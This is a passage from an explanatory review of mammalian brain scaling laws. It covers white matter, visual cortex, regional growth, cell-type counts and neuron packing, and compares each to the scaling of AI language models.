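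In some lineages, however, both structures gain neurons faster than the rest of the brain as brains get larger. In rodents and most of the other mammals sampled, the cortex has about two neurons for every one in the rest of the brain, regardless of brain size. That ratio rises to five in pigs and eleven in giraffes. The exact value of the hoofed mammals' exponent, 1.852, is uncertain because it is based on only five species, but the rise is large.

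### White matter and the cost of wiring

White matter provides a separate test because its volume depends on the length and thickness of its fibres as well as the number of neurons. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured white and grey matter in 45 species of mammals. White-matter volume grew as grey-matter volume to the power 1.28 in the neocortex (the layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex) and 1.13 in the cerebellum. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

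These exponents mean that ten times as much grey matter comes with about 19 times as much white matter in the neocortex and about 13 times as much in the cerebellum. The gap widens over larger ranges, so a thousand times as much grey matter comes with about 6,900 times as much white matter in the neocortex and about 2,500 times as much in the cerebellum.

The best-known explanation for the cortical exponent comes from Zhang and Sejnowski's *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex* (2000). According to the blog post *paper a day* (2006), they plotted white and gray matter volumes for mammals from a pygmy shrew to an elephant and found a slope of 1.23. They treat the volume of white matter as the total cross-section of its fibres multiplied by their average length.

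They assumed that every square millimetre of cortex sends out the same amount of long-distance fibre, so the total cross-section of the fibres grows in proportion to the area of the cortical sheet. That area is the grey-matter volume divided by the thickness of the cortex. Thickness grows only as about the 0.10 power of grey-matter volume, so area grows as about the 0.90 power. They also assumed that the brain packs its fibres compactly and that average fibre length grows in proportion to the brain's width, which grows as the 1/3 power of volume. Adding 0.90 and 0.33 gives 1.23, the measured slope. With a thousand times as much grey matter, the sheet has about 500 times the area and the fibres are ten times longer, so the white matter is about 5,000 times larger.

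On this account, white matter outgrows grey matter because distances grow, even though each patch of cortex keeps the same wiring. The same reasoning may explain the cerebellum's lower exponent. Distant parts of the cerebellar surface have few direct connections, so the cerebellum needs fewer fibres that cross the whole structure. Bush and Allman suggested only that the two regions differ in their connections, in the fine structure of their white matter, or in both.

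Brain scans support parts of this account. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate Brain*, a scan study of 14 primate species, found that white matter outgrows cortical grey matter and cortical area grows as the 0.85 power of the volume of the cerebrum. The exponent would be 2/3 if the cerebrum kept the same shape as it grew, and the extra area comes from folding. Another study, *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species*, used the known relation between grey and white matter to check its scans.

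Later measurements cast doubt on the word "universal" in Zhang and Sejnowski's title. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume*, found exponents of 1.25 for five rodents and 1.18 for a group of ten primates and a tree shrew. The exponents are close, but the coefficients differ between the two groups. A capybara's cortex has about 30% as much white matter as grey matter, while a capuchin monkey's, with somewhat less grey matter, has 61%.

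Relative to the number of cortical neurons, white matter grows with an exponent of 2.01 in rodents and 1.08 in primates, so ten times as many neurons come with roughly 100 times as much white matter in a rodent and 12 times as much in a primate. The two groups have similar slopes when white matter is plotted against grey matter because a rodent's grey matter also grows quickly as it gains neurons.

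Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, compared several lineages and concluded that white matter has no universal relation to grey matter and that brains do not minimise its volume. They found that their group's equation for predicting how folded a cortex will be also predicts the ratio of grey to white matter, given the cortex's thickness. If they are right, the amount of white matter follows from the mechanics of folding a sheet of a given thickness, and Zhang and Sejnowski's match of 1.23 with 1.23 is partly luck.

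The assumption about fibre length also looks doubtful. In the cortex, the number of connections falls roughly exponentially with distance, and *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* compared how quickly it falls in the mouse, marmoset and macaque. Typical connection length grew as about the 0.23 power of grey-matter volume, not the 0.33 power. At that rate, a brain with a thousand times as much grey matter would be ten times as wide, but its typical connection would be only about five times as long. Larger brains therefore seem to keep more of their connections local. Putting 0.23 into Zhang and Sejnowski's argument would lower the predicted exponent to about 1.13, and something else, such as thicker fibres, would have to explain the gap between that and the measured exponent. But the 0.23 estimate comes from only three species, and the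 measure includes many short connections that never enter the white matter.

Signal speed may matter as well as volume. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* argues that keeping long fibres apart from local circuits shortens the delays in a highly connected network. The theory uses the number of connections and the thickness of the fibres to predict a cortex about a millimetre thick, which is roughly right. It explains why brains have white matter, so it is compatible with Zhang and Sejnowski's argument about how quickly white matter grows.

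In an artificial network, connecting two units takes one weight, however far apart their values are stored in the hardware. Moving data between chips takes time and energy, but it doesn't add parameters. Part of the growth of a large brain, the extra wiring needed to span longer distances, therefore has no counterpart in the growth of a language model's parameter count.

### Why visual cortex outgrows its input

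The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. It receives most of those signals through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus. Stevens (2001), in *An evolutionary scaling law for the primate visual system*, compared the two structures in 23 species of tarsiers, monkeys, apes and humans. The number of V1 neurons grew as the number of LGN neurons raised to the power 1.54 ± 0.07, which Stevens took to be 3/2. A tarsier has 87 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron, and a human has 356.

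Stevens derived the 3/2 exponent from what V1 does. The LGN has about as many neurons as the eye has output cells, so its neuron count works like the number of pixels in an image. If that number quadruples, the image becomes twice as fine in each direction, and V1 needs four times as many positions to represent it without losing detail. V1 also represents the angle of any edge at each position, with different neurons responding to different angles. A finer image makes smaller tilts detectable, because a smaller tilt shifts the end of a line by one pixel. With twice the resolution, V1 needs twice as many neurons at each position to distinguish angles twice as finely. Four times as many positions with twice as many neurons each makes eight times as many neurons, and 8 is 4 to the power 3/2.

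In general, the argument is that V1 turns a two-dimensional map into a three-dimensional one, with angle as the third dimension. Features with only two possible values, such as which eye a signal came from, need a number of neurons proportional to the number representing angles, so they change the coefficient but not the exponent.

Two further comparisons fit this account. The volumes of V1 and the LGN vary severalfold between people, and 24 human brains fell along the same line as the 23 species. The volume of the whole neocortex also grows with that of the whole thalamus, at about the same slope as V1 with the LGN. Stevens suggested that other cortical areas may work the same way, each adding a dimension to some more abstract map, but the similar slope could have other causes.

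The law's weakness is that Stevens calculated the neuron numbers from volumes. V1's volume grows only as the 1.125 power of the LGN's volume. Stevens got an exponent of 1.54 by converting both volumes to neuron numbers, using LGN cell densities from a 1967 thesis and assuming that every square millimetre of V1 covers the same number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel's group later found that this number varies threefold across the cortex of different primates. But it doesn't rise or fall consistently with the number of cortical neurons, so the assumption may add more scatter than bias.

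Direct counts support the direction of the result. Collins, Leitch and colleagues (2012), in *Faster scaling of visual neurons in cortical areas relative to subcortical structures*, counted neurons in 11 non-human primate species and found that V1 gains neurons much faster than the LGN does. They also found that V1 has about 36% of cortical neurons in small and large brains alike, while MT, which processes motion, has about 3%. V1 therefore has an exponent of roughly 1 against the whole cortex and well above 1 against the LGN.

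If Stevens is right, brain regions can grow with different exponents without any change in design. A larger V1 does the same job at a higher resolution, and that job requires the cortex to grow faster than its input. Similarly, some parts of a transformer grow faster than others when engineers widen it.

### One growth schedule or many separate changes?

Biologists have long argued about whether evolution enlarges the brain as a whole or one region at a time. Finlay and Darlington (1995) argued for coordinated growth in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*. They examined 131 species of primates, bats and insect-eating mammals, and found that whole-brain size predicted the size of nearly every brain structure, with the olfactory system as the exception.

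Their explanation is based on the timing of development. The precursor cells of each region divide for a certain time before they turn into neurons, and the regions finish in much the same order across mammals. Those that finish last, including the neocortex, become disproportionately large in big brains. A simplified example shows how a single change in timing could produce a power law with a different exponent for each region. Suppose the precursors of one region double in number ten times and those of another double fifteen times. If evolution lengthens the whole schedule by a fifth, the first region gets two more doublings and becomes four times larger, while the second gets three more and becomes eight times larger. However much the schedule is lengthened, the second region grows as the first to the power 1.5.

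Barton and Harvey (2000), in *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals*, argued that regions also change separately. They found that the neocortex is about five times larger in primates than in insect-eating mammals with the same amount of other brain tissue, and that strongly connected structures tend to change size together, independently of the rest of the brain. We would expect this if natural selection enlarged particular systems, such as vision, in the animals that used them most.

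The two sides disagree less about the data than it seems. Mammal brains vary more than 100,000-fold in mass, so a fivefold difference in a region's size is a modest vertical shift on a log-log plot that covers the full range. Brain size can therefore predict most of the variation in a region's size even when species with equally large brains differ fivefold, a difference that may matter a great deal to the animal. Much of Barton and Harvey's evidence also concerns coefficients. Two groups can have the same exponent while one has far more cortex at any given brain size.

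Herculano-Houzel and colleagues objected to both sides' use of volume, since the same volume can hold very different numbers of neurons. They found that cortex and cerebellum gain neurons together in every group, and that where neurons are larger in one structure, they tend to be larger in the others too, though their size increases at different rates. But hoofed mammals and primates each depart from the common pattern, and so do shrews and moles, whose olfactory bulbs gain neurons with an exponent of 2.1 against the cortex, compared with 0.77 in rodents and several other groups. This favours a shared schedule that evolution has altered in particular places, with more variation than Finlay and Darlington's model allows but much less than if each structure varied freely.

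Whether brain regions also changed size separately matters more to the scaling hypothesis than the exponents alone. If brains grew entirely on one schedule, larger brains would be enlarged versions of smaller ones in a fairly strong sense, even with unequal exponents. With each separate change, evolution altered the brain's proportions in a way that growth on that schedule would not.

### Is the human prefrontal cortex larger than expected?

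The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobe, supports planning and self-control, and popular accounts often attribute human intelligence to its size. Humans have a large prefrontal cortex, but researchers dispute whether it is larger than expected for a primate with such a large brain.

*Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* is one of the studies that found unusual frontal growth. In a sample of 18 monkeys and apes, the group that includes humans, frontal lobe volume grew as the volume of the rest of the brain to the power 1.19. The exponent for the non-frontal cortex was 0.99. White matter grew relative to grey matter almost identically in the two regions, with exponents of 1.18 and 1.17.

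An exponent of 1.19 means that when the rest of the brain becomes ten times larger, the frontal lobe becomes about 15 times larger. The frontal lobe should therefore make up a large share of the brain in any very large-brained primate that follows the trend. To show that humans are exceptional, researchers would have to show that the human frontal lobe is larger than the trend predicts.

Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, tested that claim on five sets of data and found that human frontal lobes are about as large as expected from the sizes of other brain structures. Gabi and colleagues (2016) counted neurons instead and found that the prefrontal region contains about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. But Donahue and colleagues (2018) estimated that the prefrontal share of cortical grey matter is up to 1.9 times as large in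 humans as in macaques, and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees.

The studies conflict partly because they define the region differently. The frontal lobe includes areas that control movement as well as the prefrontal cortex, and no visible groove marks where the prefrontal cortex begins. Gabi and colleagues counted the tissue in front of a simple anatomical landmark, while Donahue and colleagues mapped the boundary from tissue structure. Donahue's ratios do not by themselves contradict Barton and Venditti, because a share larger than a macaque's may still lie on the primate trend. The evidence for a steep frontal exponent in primates is stronger than the evidence that humans depart from the primate trend.

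The wiring of the human prefrontal cortex may still be distinctive. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* compared how the volume of white matter in different parts of the human cortex scales with the number of non-neuronal cells in it, which indicates total fibre length. The exponent was 0.82 at the back of the brain, 1.36 in the prefrontal cortex and 1.15 elsewhere. An exponent above 1 suggests that fibres get thicker on average where there are more of them, and thicker fibres carry signals faster. These exponents come from comparisons within the human brain, so they don't show how any region grew during evolution.

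### Energy use is nearly uniform

Energy use mostly scales the same way across brain regions, even if the regions grow with different exponents. In the 2007 analysis mentioned earlier, Jan Karbowski found nearly the same exponent, about −0.15, for glucose use per unit volume across grey-matter structures. For the whole brain, total glucose use grew as brain volume to the power 0.86, so a brain ten times larger uses about seven times as much energy.

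This is compatible with the regional differences in the tables above because Karbowski's exponent describes a different variable, energy use per cubic centimetre of tissue. A cubic centimetre of cortex contains fewer but larger neurons in a big rodent than in a small one. One plausible reason for the uniformity is that grey matter spends much of its energy at synapses, whose density varies less between species than neuron density does. The uniformity counts against treating each region as a separate kind of machine. As brains get larger, cortex and subcortical structures gain mass at different rates, but their energy use per unit volume falls at nearly the same rate.

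### From growth to ability

Researchers proposed measuring intelligence anatomically by dividing the volume of the cortex by the volume of the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, on the theory that the medulla reflects the work of running the body and any surplus of cortex is available for thought. The ratio correlated with behavioural data on primates. But so did total brain size, the cortex's share of the brain, and brain size relative to body size, so researchers could not tell from the data which of them mattered.

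Humans have about 24 cortical neurons for every neuron in the rest of the brain, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 27 in the bonnet macaque and 20 in the much smaller squirrel monkey. Ranking species by this ratio would therefore put the bonnet macaque above humans. Ranking by exponent would be no better. It would put hoofed mammals above primates, because their cortex outgrows the rest of the brain faster.

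Volumes are even harder to interpret. *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?* points out that an area can expand because it has more cells or larger cells, and that these changes may have different effects on what the area can do. The article argues that volume is still informative for V1, where scientists know a good deal about what the area represents. A larger V1 has room for a finer map of the visual field and more detail about features such as the angle of an edge, so it could support more accurate perception.

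Stevens's law allows a rough estimate of how much visual resolution improves as V1 grows. If the number of LGN neurons sets the resolution of the image, resolution in each direction grows as the square root of that number, and therefore as the cube root of the number of V1 neurons. Doubling it would take eight times as many V1 neurons. This is close to a performance exponent for a brain region, but it depends on the assumption that V1 preserves all the detail it receives, and Stevens did not test it against measurements of eyesight. The exponent, 1/3, happens to match the one that Liu and Gore predict for the parameters of language models, although theirs describes error in predicting text rather than the sharpness of an image. The estimate is possible only because V1's task is so well understood, and nobody knows what the equivalent of image resolution would be for the prefrontal cortex.

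## Do some regions grow by copying and others by adding new cell types?

In a mouse, most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but most types of neuron are in the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates drives such as hunger, thirst and sleep. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, explain this with two scaling laws. They argue that regions that learn grow by repeating the same units, so the number of types increases more slowly than the number of neurons, while in regions that control innate behaviour it increases faster. The mouse pattern is well supported, but the exponents are much less certain, and the second law seems to fail when applied to the human brain.

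### Counting kinds of neuron

Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, but different cells use different ones. A gene in use produces RNA, so the RNA in a cell shows which genes are active there. To count cell types, researchers break up brain tissue, read the RNA in each cell or nucleus, and use a program to group cells with similar patterns. Each group, called a cluster, serves as a working definition of a cell type. They then read RNA in thin slices of intact brain to locate each cluster.

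Before researchers could sort neurons by their RNA, anatomists sorted them mainly by shape, connections and a few marker proteins. The retina turned out to have dozens of types, and the retina researcher Richard Masland estimated that the cortex might have as many as 1,000. In 2018 researchers used RNA to sort cortical cells into 133 types, according to the Allen Institute's *A comprehensive 'parts list' of the brain built from its components* (2018).

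Atlases of the whole mouse brain followed in 2023. For *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) read RNA from about 7 million cells, kept the best 4 million, and sorted them into 5,322 clusters, 98% of them neuronal. For *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, a second team that included Chen and Macosko (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) read RNA from 4.4 million nuclei taken from 92 places in the brain. They kept dividing groups of nuclei until the parts no longer differed by at least three marker genes, which gave 4,998 clusters.

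Both teams found the greatest variety in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The midbrain and most of the hindbrain make up the brainstem. Yao and colleagues also grouped their clusters into broader subclasses.

| Neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex and hippocampus, excitatory | 38 | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum and pallidum, inhibitory | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and nearby amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
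| Thalamus, excitatory | 10 | 148 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, mostly excitatory | 84 | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 75 | 1,040 |

The second and third rows overlap slightly, and the table leaves out the cerebellum's granule cells, which are extremely numerous but have few types. The last two rows contain nearly half of all neuronal clusters, while the excitatory neurons of the cortex and hippocampus account for a tenth. Uneven sampling doesn't explain the difference, because Yao and colleagues profiled far more cells from the cortex than from the brainstem. They also lost many large, fragile neurons from the midbrain and hindbrain while preparing the tissue, so the true difference may be greater.

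Most clusters in the cortex and cerebellum are also spread widely and shared by neighbouring areas, while most in the hypothalamus and brainstem are confined to small patches. Hongkui Zeng, who helped lead the Allen Institute's atlas, told The Scientist in *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain* that the team had expected other regions to resemble the cortex.

### Learning and steering

Chen and Macosko explain the pattern by dividing the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, made up of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, learns from experience during an animal's life. The steering subsystem, made up of the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a structure next to the striatum), controls reflexes and innate drives.

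Chen and Macosko took this division from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, and they thank him for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. In *Two subsystems*, a post in his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes argues that each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses. Visual signals, for example, go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain with innate responses to certain sights. Adam Marblestone, whom Chen and Macosko also thank, helped popularise the division in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk.

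According to Chen and Macosko, the learning subsystem can grow by copying because its methods are general. An area of cortex handles faces or music mainly because of the signals it receives, so it doesn't need special cells for either. The human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's within about 6 million years, and they attribute this to precursor cells dividing more, which produced more copies of the same circuits.

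Innate behaviour is harder to build by copying. To swallow, an animal must contract dozens of muscles in the right order while a circuit in the medulla tracks its breathing, so that food stays out of the airway. Learning this by trial and error would be slow and dangerous, so the genome has to specify the circuit. More copies of the swallowing circuit would not help an animal regulate its temperature. Chen and Macosko therefore expect each new innate behaviour to require new types of neuron.

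They compare the number of neurons in the learning subsystem to the number of weights in an artificial network. They compare the steering subsystem to a reward function, the rule that scores a program's results in reinforcement learning. The chess program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all its strategy from those scores. An animal's reward function has to cover much more, including hunger, pain, itch and loneliness. Experimenters can make rodents thirsty or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem.

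An innate reward function also has to work for things that didn't exist when it evolved. In the December 2025 interview with Patel, Marblestone described Byrnes's proposed solution with the example of a fear of spiders. Some neurons in the hypothalamus might be active whenever an animal flinches at something small and dark skittering towards it. Part of the amygdala learns to predict that activity a moment in advance from cortical signals, which include learned concepts. The predictor can therefore come to respond to the word "spider", even though that response could not be innate. Marblestone called the theory "very speculative", but it is one way a fixed steering subsystem could direct a flexible learner.

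In *Cell types*, the computational neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains why each drive might need its own type of cell. He used to lean towards treating a neuron's type as an "implementation detail", until conversations with Marblestone, Byrnes and others began to persuade him otherwise. He explains that a genome is far too small to list every connection in a brain, but it can give a developing neuron particular surface molecules that help determine which other neurons it connects to. A separate cell type therefore lets the genome wire one group of neurons differently from its neighbours. Learned connections don't need separate cell types, because experience adjusts them later.

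### Two exponents without numbers

The proposed laws relate the number of cell types, T, to the number of neurons, N, through T = k·N^a. Ten times as many neurons would come with about 1.6 times as many types if a is 0.2, and about 16 times as many if a is 1.2. Chen and Macosko put a below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem, but they don't give a value for either exponent in the text or captions.

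Their evidence is a plot of the number of neurons and cell types in each mouse brain region. The neuron counts come from an earlier survey, the Blue Brain Cell Atlas, and the type counts come from their own team's atlas. A separate diagram illustrates the two laws with a shallow line and a steep one. Langlieb and colleagues divided the mouse brain into 12 main regions, so a line fitted to either subsystem at that level would depend on about six points.

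The slope would also depend on where anatomists draw the boundaries between regions. Suppose two equal-sized areas of cortex have the same 100 cell types. Treating them as one region doubles the neurons but adds no types, which gives an exponent of 0. If two equal-sized brainstem nuclei (compact groups of neurons) instead have 100 types each, with none in common, treating them as one region doubles both the neurons and the types, which gives an exponent of 1.

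Pure copying therefore predicts an exponent near 0, and separate circuits predict one near 1. An exponent above 1 requires large steering regions to have more cell types per neuron than small ones. The swallowing example explains why new behaviours need new cell types, but not why the number of types should grow proportionally faster than the number of neurons. The contrast between the subsystems could be real even if the steering exponent is exactly 1.

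### Does the count depend on the method?

The number of cell types counted in a brain depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the cells. The preprint of a third mouse atlas, *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas*, reports 5,200 clusters, but that team used genes chosen to separate Yao and colleagues' clusters, so its total is not an independent check on theirs. *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* reports that a different method gave only 308 clusters for the whole mouse brain, 262 of them neuronal.

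Yao and colleagues warn that some clusters may not be cell types. When they tested their sorting by reclassifying cells, the program put about 87% of cells in the right cluster, compared with 98% in the right subclass. Langlieb and colleagues note that some clusters may be temporary states that change with the time of day or an animal's experience.

The problem could affect the two subsystems unequally. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem differ from one another in fewer genes than clusters in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum do, so a stricter definition of a type might merge more of the steering clusters. Their finding also fits poorly with Chen and Macosko's description of the steering types as "highly discrete".

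Counting subclasses instead of clusters would probably mostly change the coefficient and leave the exponent about the same, because every row of the table has between 14 and 20 clusters per subclass. The midbrain and hindbrain also have about half of the neuronal clusters and about half of the neuronal subclasses. However, both levels come from the same data and the same team, so a different method could still change the exponent.

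The comparison also depends on the size of the regions being compared. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in a single area of cortex than in many of the small nuclei of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The brainstem has more types in total largely because its many nuclei share few of them, so a cubic millimetre of cortex is not necessarily simpler than a cubic millimetre of brainstem.

### Do larger brains have more types?

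Even a perfect count in mice would only compare different regions of one brain. The hypothalamus is not a smaller version of the midbrain, so a line through both doesn't show what happens when either one grows. The structural exponents in the previous section came from comparing species with brains of very different sizes, and establishing a law about growth would require the same kind of comparison.

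Researchers at the Allen Institute compared more than 570,000 cells from the middle temporal gyrus, an area associated with language, in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Cell types were largely the same in all five species, according to EMBS, the engineering society that reported the work. A human cortex is many times larger than a marmoset's, so this is good support for growth by copying, at least in one area of primate cortex.

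The steering law fits the data much worse. Humans have about 700 million neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, about 70 times the roughly 10 million estimated for a mouse from typical rodent ratios. Mice have nearly 2,500 clusters in the midbrain and hindbrain. If types grew in proportion to neurons, humans would have over 170,000 there, and an exponent above 1 would imply even more. But *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (Axios, 2023) reports that the first atlas of the human brain contains just over 3,300 types for the whole brain.

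This comparison is rough because the neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum include some that belong to neither the midbrain nor the hindbrain, and because the human survey was less thorough than the mouse ones. Ed Lein, who led several of the human studies, told The New York Times (2023) that the atlas was a first draft and would miss some types. Rare types are the easiest to miss, and Chen and Macosko note that most steering types are rare. But the shortfall is about fiftyfold, much larger than the 17-fold difference between the mouse counts of 308 and 5,322. Unless the human atlas missed nearly all the types in the brainstem, the growth of the steering subsystem between mouse-sized and human-sized brains must also have come largely from copying.

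The two mouse teams also disagree about how the pattern evolved. Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding cell types to the steering subsystem, and they cite a midbrain population that appeared relatively recently. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain, which handle survival, are ancient and have changed little, while cell types in the upper parts, including the cortex, have diversified faster. Comparing the same regions in several species with one method would test both views.

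### Do intelligent systems need many types of neuron?

At the 2023 CBMM panel, Manolis Kellis asked whether a giant cortex would do as well as a varied brain. His question came out of medical research, where researchers have linked schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease to particular subclasses of neuron. Those links show that variety among neurons matters for disease, but not whether it matters for intelligence.

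Hinton guessed that far fewer cell types would be enough, and compared his view to Francis Crick's view that evolution is a tinkerer. He still thought that a brain needs several types, and pointed out that AI models already have a little of this diversity. For example, layer normalisation, which keeps the signals in a network within a steady range, was inspired by the way some neurons inhibit others.

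The mouse atlases partly support him. The cortex has far fewer types than Masland estimated, and the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons but very few types. The number of types in a region seems to reflect how much of its wiring the genome specifies, which is a poor guide to how much computing the region does. Chen and Macosko would still reject a giant cortex as a complete design, because it could learn but would have no drives to direct its learning.

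Sutskever replied that large trained networks probably contain many types of neuron too. Units in an artificial network all start out much alike, and training makes them respond to different features, so their types differ in what they do. The types in a cell atlas differ in which genes they use, and the two groupings need not match. The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* explains that many neurons respond to several variables at once, depending on the context, so cells of one genetic type can play many roles.

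Sutskever's prediction therefore fits Chen and Macosko's account of the cortex, in which experience creates most of the specialisation. But it doesn't show that training would produce the equivalent of a hypothalamus. Training can only create the specialised parts that its loss or reward function favours, and in Chen and Macosko's comparison the hypothalamus is part of the reward function.

### What this means for the scaling hypothesis

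The review fits the weak form of the scaling hypothesis well. If evolution enlarged the cortex by repeating one design, there is a biological precedent for making a learning system larger without redesigning it. Transformers repeat their design even more closely, because a larger one usually has the same few kinds of component as a smaller one. But an exponent for cell types is a structural exponent, so it can't confirm that performance improves with size.

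The strong form is less well supported, because it holds that a simple learning method is enough. In Chen and Macosko's account, evolution always paired the learner with an elaborate set of innate goals. Marblestone suspects that these built-in training signals help explain why people learn so much from so little data. If he is right, enlarging a network while keeping a simple loss function would leave out a large part of what makes brains efficient.

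How serious this is for the strong form depends on which drives intelligence needs. Thousands of steering types may be devoted to keeping a body alive through functions such as swallowing, which a computer program doesn't need. Byrnes separates innate drives that are plausibly essential for general intelligence, such as curiosity, from others, such as the drive to be kind to one's friends. The atlases can't show how large the essential group is, because researchers know little about what most of the newly found types do.

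Chen and Macosko's conclusion about AI concerns systems' goals more than their abilities. Developers typically train a language model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour using a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements of the answers. Chen and Macosko suggest that systems trained this way are hard to align with human intentions because they lack the many competing drives that evolution built into brains. But a reward model is itself a trained network of repeated units that can represent complicated preferences in its weights, so an artificial reward function could become as complex as an animal's without new kinds of component. Brains may need so many steering cell types only because a genome has to specify innate goals before learning begins.

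## Did primates and humans find a better way to scale?

In a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever showed a log-log plot of brain mass against body mass. Most mammals, including the non-human primates, fell along one line, while the hominids fell along a steeper one. He suggested that AI researchers could also find a different way to scale, as evolution had, and that what they had scaled until then was only the first thing they had worked out how to scale.

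Sutskever used "hominids" to mean humans and their extinct relatives, such as Neanderthals. Many biologists now call this group hominins, because "hominids" can also include the great apes. He said he found the chart on Google, and he did not name a study behind it. The idea goes back to at least 1974, when, according to *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026), Pilbeam and Gould proposed that brains scaled with bodies differently in human ancestors than in other primates.

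Primates fit more neurons into a given mass of brain than most other mammals do. This finding is well supported, though it is separate from the chart's and easily confused with it. Hominin brains also grew faster than hominin bodies, but this is much weaker evidence of a new way to scale.

### Packing neurons into less brain

In *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians*, Neves, Ferreira and colleagues (2014) used the nucleus-counting method described earlier on five small afrotherians, an old African branch of mammals that also includes elephants. They compared them with three groups that members of the team had already studied, by fitting whole-brain mass (without the olfactory bulb) as a power of the number of neurons.

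| Lineage | Exponent, brain mass against neurons | Brain mass with ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rodents and rabbits | 1.50 | 32 times |
| Afrotherians | 1.45 | 28 times |
| Primates and tree shrews | 1.13 | 13 times |
| Shrews and moles | 1.02 | 10 times |

The gap between rodents and primates widens as the number of neurons increases. With a hundred times as many neurons, a rodent's brain would be about 1,000 times heavier but a primate's only about 180 times heavier, because neurons get larger as brains grow in rodents but mostly stay the same size in primates.

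Humans follow the primate rule, which is why researchers call the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. A rhesus macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons in a brain of about 87 grams. A human has about 86 billion, or 13 times as many. With the primate exponent of 1.13, a macaque's brain enlarged to 86 billion neurons would weigh about 1.6 kilograms, close to the human brain's roughly 1.5 kilograms. With the rodent exponent, the enlarged brain would weigh over 4 kilograms.

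The contrast is sharper for the rock hyrax, an afrotherian about the size of a rabbit, which has 756 million neurons in a 17-gram brain. Under the afrotherian scaling rule, a hyrax with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 16 kilograms, more than six times the weight of the whole animal. The exact figure means little because the calculation extrapolates the rule far beyond the species it came from, but a brain built that way would clearly be impractical.

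"Scaled-up" here refers only to mass and cell numbers. Human brains could still be wired unusually, and there is some evidence that the prefrontal cortex is. But humans don't pack their neurons any better than other primates do, so they inherited whatever advantage the packing gave them.

Shrews and moles pack neurons at least as economically as primates do. Neves and colleagues suggest that the scaling rules shared by afrotherians and rodents may be those of the common ancestor of placental mammals. If so, economical packing probably evolved at least twice, and one of the lineages in which it evolved still has some of the smallest brains of any mammals. The way these animals live doesn't seem to explain their economical packing. Golden moles and elephant shrews have habits so similar to those of true moles and shrews that biologists used to classify them together, but they are afrotherians,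 which scale like rodents. However, the afrotherian exponent is based on only nine animals, so its closeness to the rodent exponent could be partly luck.

### Why a plot against body mass hides the packing

Sutskever's chart has no neuron counts on either axis. Neves and colleagues also fitted the number of neurons and brain mass against body mass, and *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* did the same for hoofed mammals.

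| Lineage | Neurons against body mass | Brain mass against body mass |
|---|---|---|
| Hoofed mammals | 0.425 | 0.555 |
| Rodents and rabbits | 0.451 | 0.712 |
| Afrotherians | 0.505 | 0.781 |
| Shrews and moles | 0.717 | 0.727 |
| Primates | 0.801 | 0.934 |

The exponent in the last column is roughly the exponent beside it multiplied by the packing exponent. For rodents, 0.451 times 1.50 is 0.68, and for primates, 0.801 times 1.13 is 0.91. Two lineages can therefore have nearly the same slope on a plot of brain mass against body mass even if their neuron numbers grow at very different rates. Rodents and shrews have slopes of 0.712 and 0.727, but a species with ten times the body mass has about 2.8 times as many neurons among rodents and 5.2 times as many among shrews. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found the same problem with individual brain structures and warned that plots against body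 mass make lineages look more alike than they are.

Body mass can also change for reasons unrelated to the brain. The domestic pig lies far from the line for other hoofed mammals because its body is much too heavy for its brain, probably as a result of domestication. On a plot like Sutskever's, breeding a species for meat can shift it away from the line in the same direction as evolving a smaller brain would.

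### What the hominin slope measures

The best evidence that hominins have their own slope comes from *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021). Smaers and colleagues fitted brain mass against body mass for more than 1,400 living and extinct mammals, used a family tree to allow for shared ancestry, and searched for the branches where the relation changed. They found 30 groups with distinct lines. Hominins had the steepest line, with an exponent of 1.10, while great apes had one of the two shallowest, at 0.23. Taken literally, these exponents imply that a body ten times heavier would come with a brain about 12.5 times heavier in a hominin and 1.7 times heavier in a great ape.

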